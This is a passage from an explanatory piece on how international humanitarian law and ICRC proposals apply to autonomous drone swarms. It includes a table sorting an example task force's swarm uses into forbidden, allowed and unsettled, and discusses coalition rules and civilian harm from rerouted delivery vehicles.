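The ICRC's proposals are more specific than the agreed text. In its paper for the last expert session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as radars and tanks, which are military in themselves. A bridge becomes a military objective only through its location or the way the enemy uses it, which a machine may be unable to judge.

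It also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The August draft already prohibited the use of a weapon when people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. ICRC (2026) linked this rule to the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks, and to requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The rule would be hard for the example force to meet because its swarms are connected.

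The restriction to military objectives by nature would not have saved the two drillers, because the strike swarm was searching for rocket launchers, which are military objectives by nature. The restriction narrows what a swarm may search for, but a force still has to establish how well the swarm can recognise those targets.

### What the example force may do

The table shows how existing law applies to the example task force and where the ICRC would set stricter limits. "Allowed" assumes that the force has reviewed its weapons and taken the usual precautions.

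| Use of a swarm | Position today | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking people an officer knows to be civilians | Forbidden | It breaks the rule of distinction, whoever or whatever selects the target |
| Releasing an armed swarm whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires | Forbidden | The attack would be indiscriminate |
| Continuing an attack after an officer sees that the target has surrendered | Forbidden | The law protects people who have surrendered |
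| Surveying roads | Allowed | It is not an attack, though the data may later contribute to one |
| Sending 18 drones against an unoccupied enemy radar, with no civilians nearby | Allowed | An officer has identified the target and can weigh the harm |
| Searching a district for launchers for one hour | Unsettled | It depends on the limits, the swarm's reliability and how lawyers count the attacks |
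| Replacing a lost drone with one that carries a larger warhead | Unsettled | It is lawful only if a person's assessment covered the replacement |
| Letting one swarm's report start another swarm's attack | Unsettled | States have no agreed rule on who must review the combination |
| Letting software choose which enemy fighters to attack | Unsettled | No treaty specifically bans it, but the swarm must obey every existing rule; the ICRC wants a ban |

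A coalition may have to apply several sets of rules at once. In a force with American and Australian swarms, for example, the protocol binds only Australia as a treaty, and each government has its own review procedure. An officer could follow the stricter policy when the swarms work together, but that requires knowing both policies and deciding which is stricter for the task, when one may require more testing and the other closer supervision.

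Rerouting forty medicine delivery vehicles through a village isn't an attack, so the rules of distinction and proportionality, which govern attacks, don't apply to the choice of track. The protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations, but lawyers often read this as covering movements connected with combat, which a delivery to a clinic may not be. An injured resident might therefore depend on local traffic law, the force's safety rules or an agreement between the governments about claims. The instrument that states are now drafting would probably not help, since the vehicles carry no weapons.
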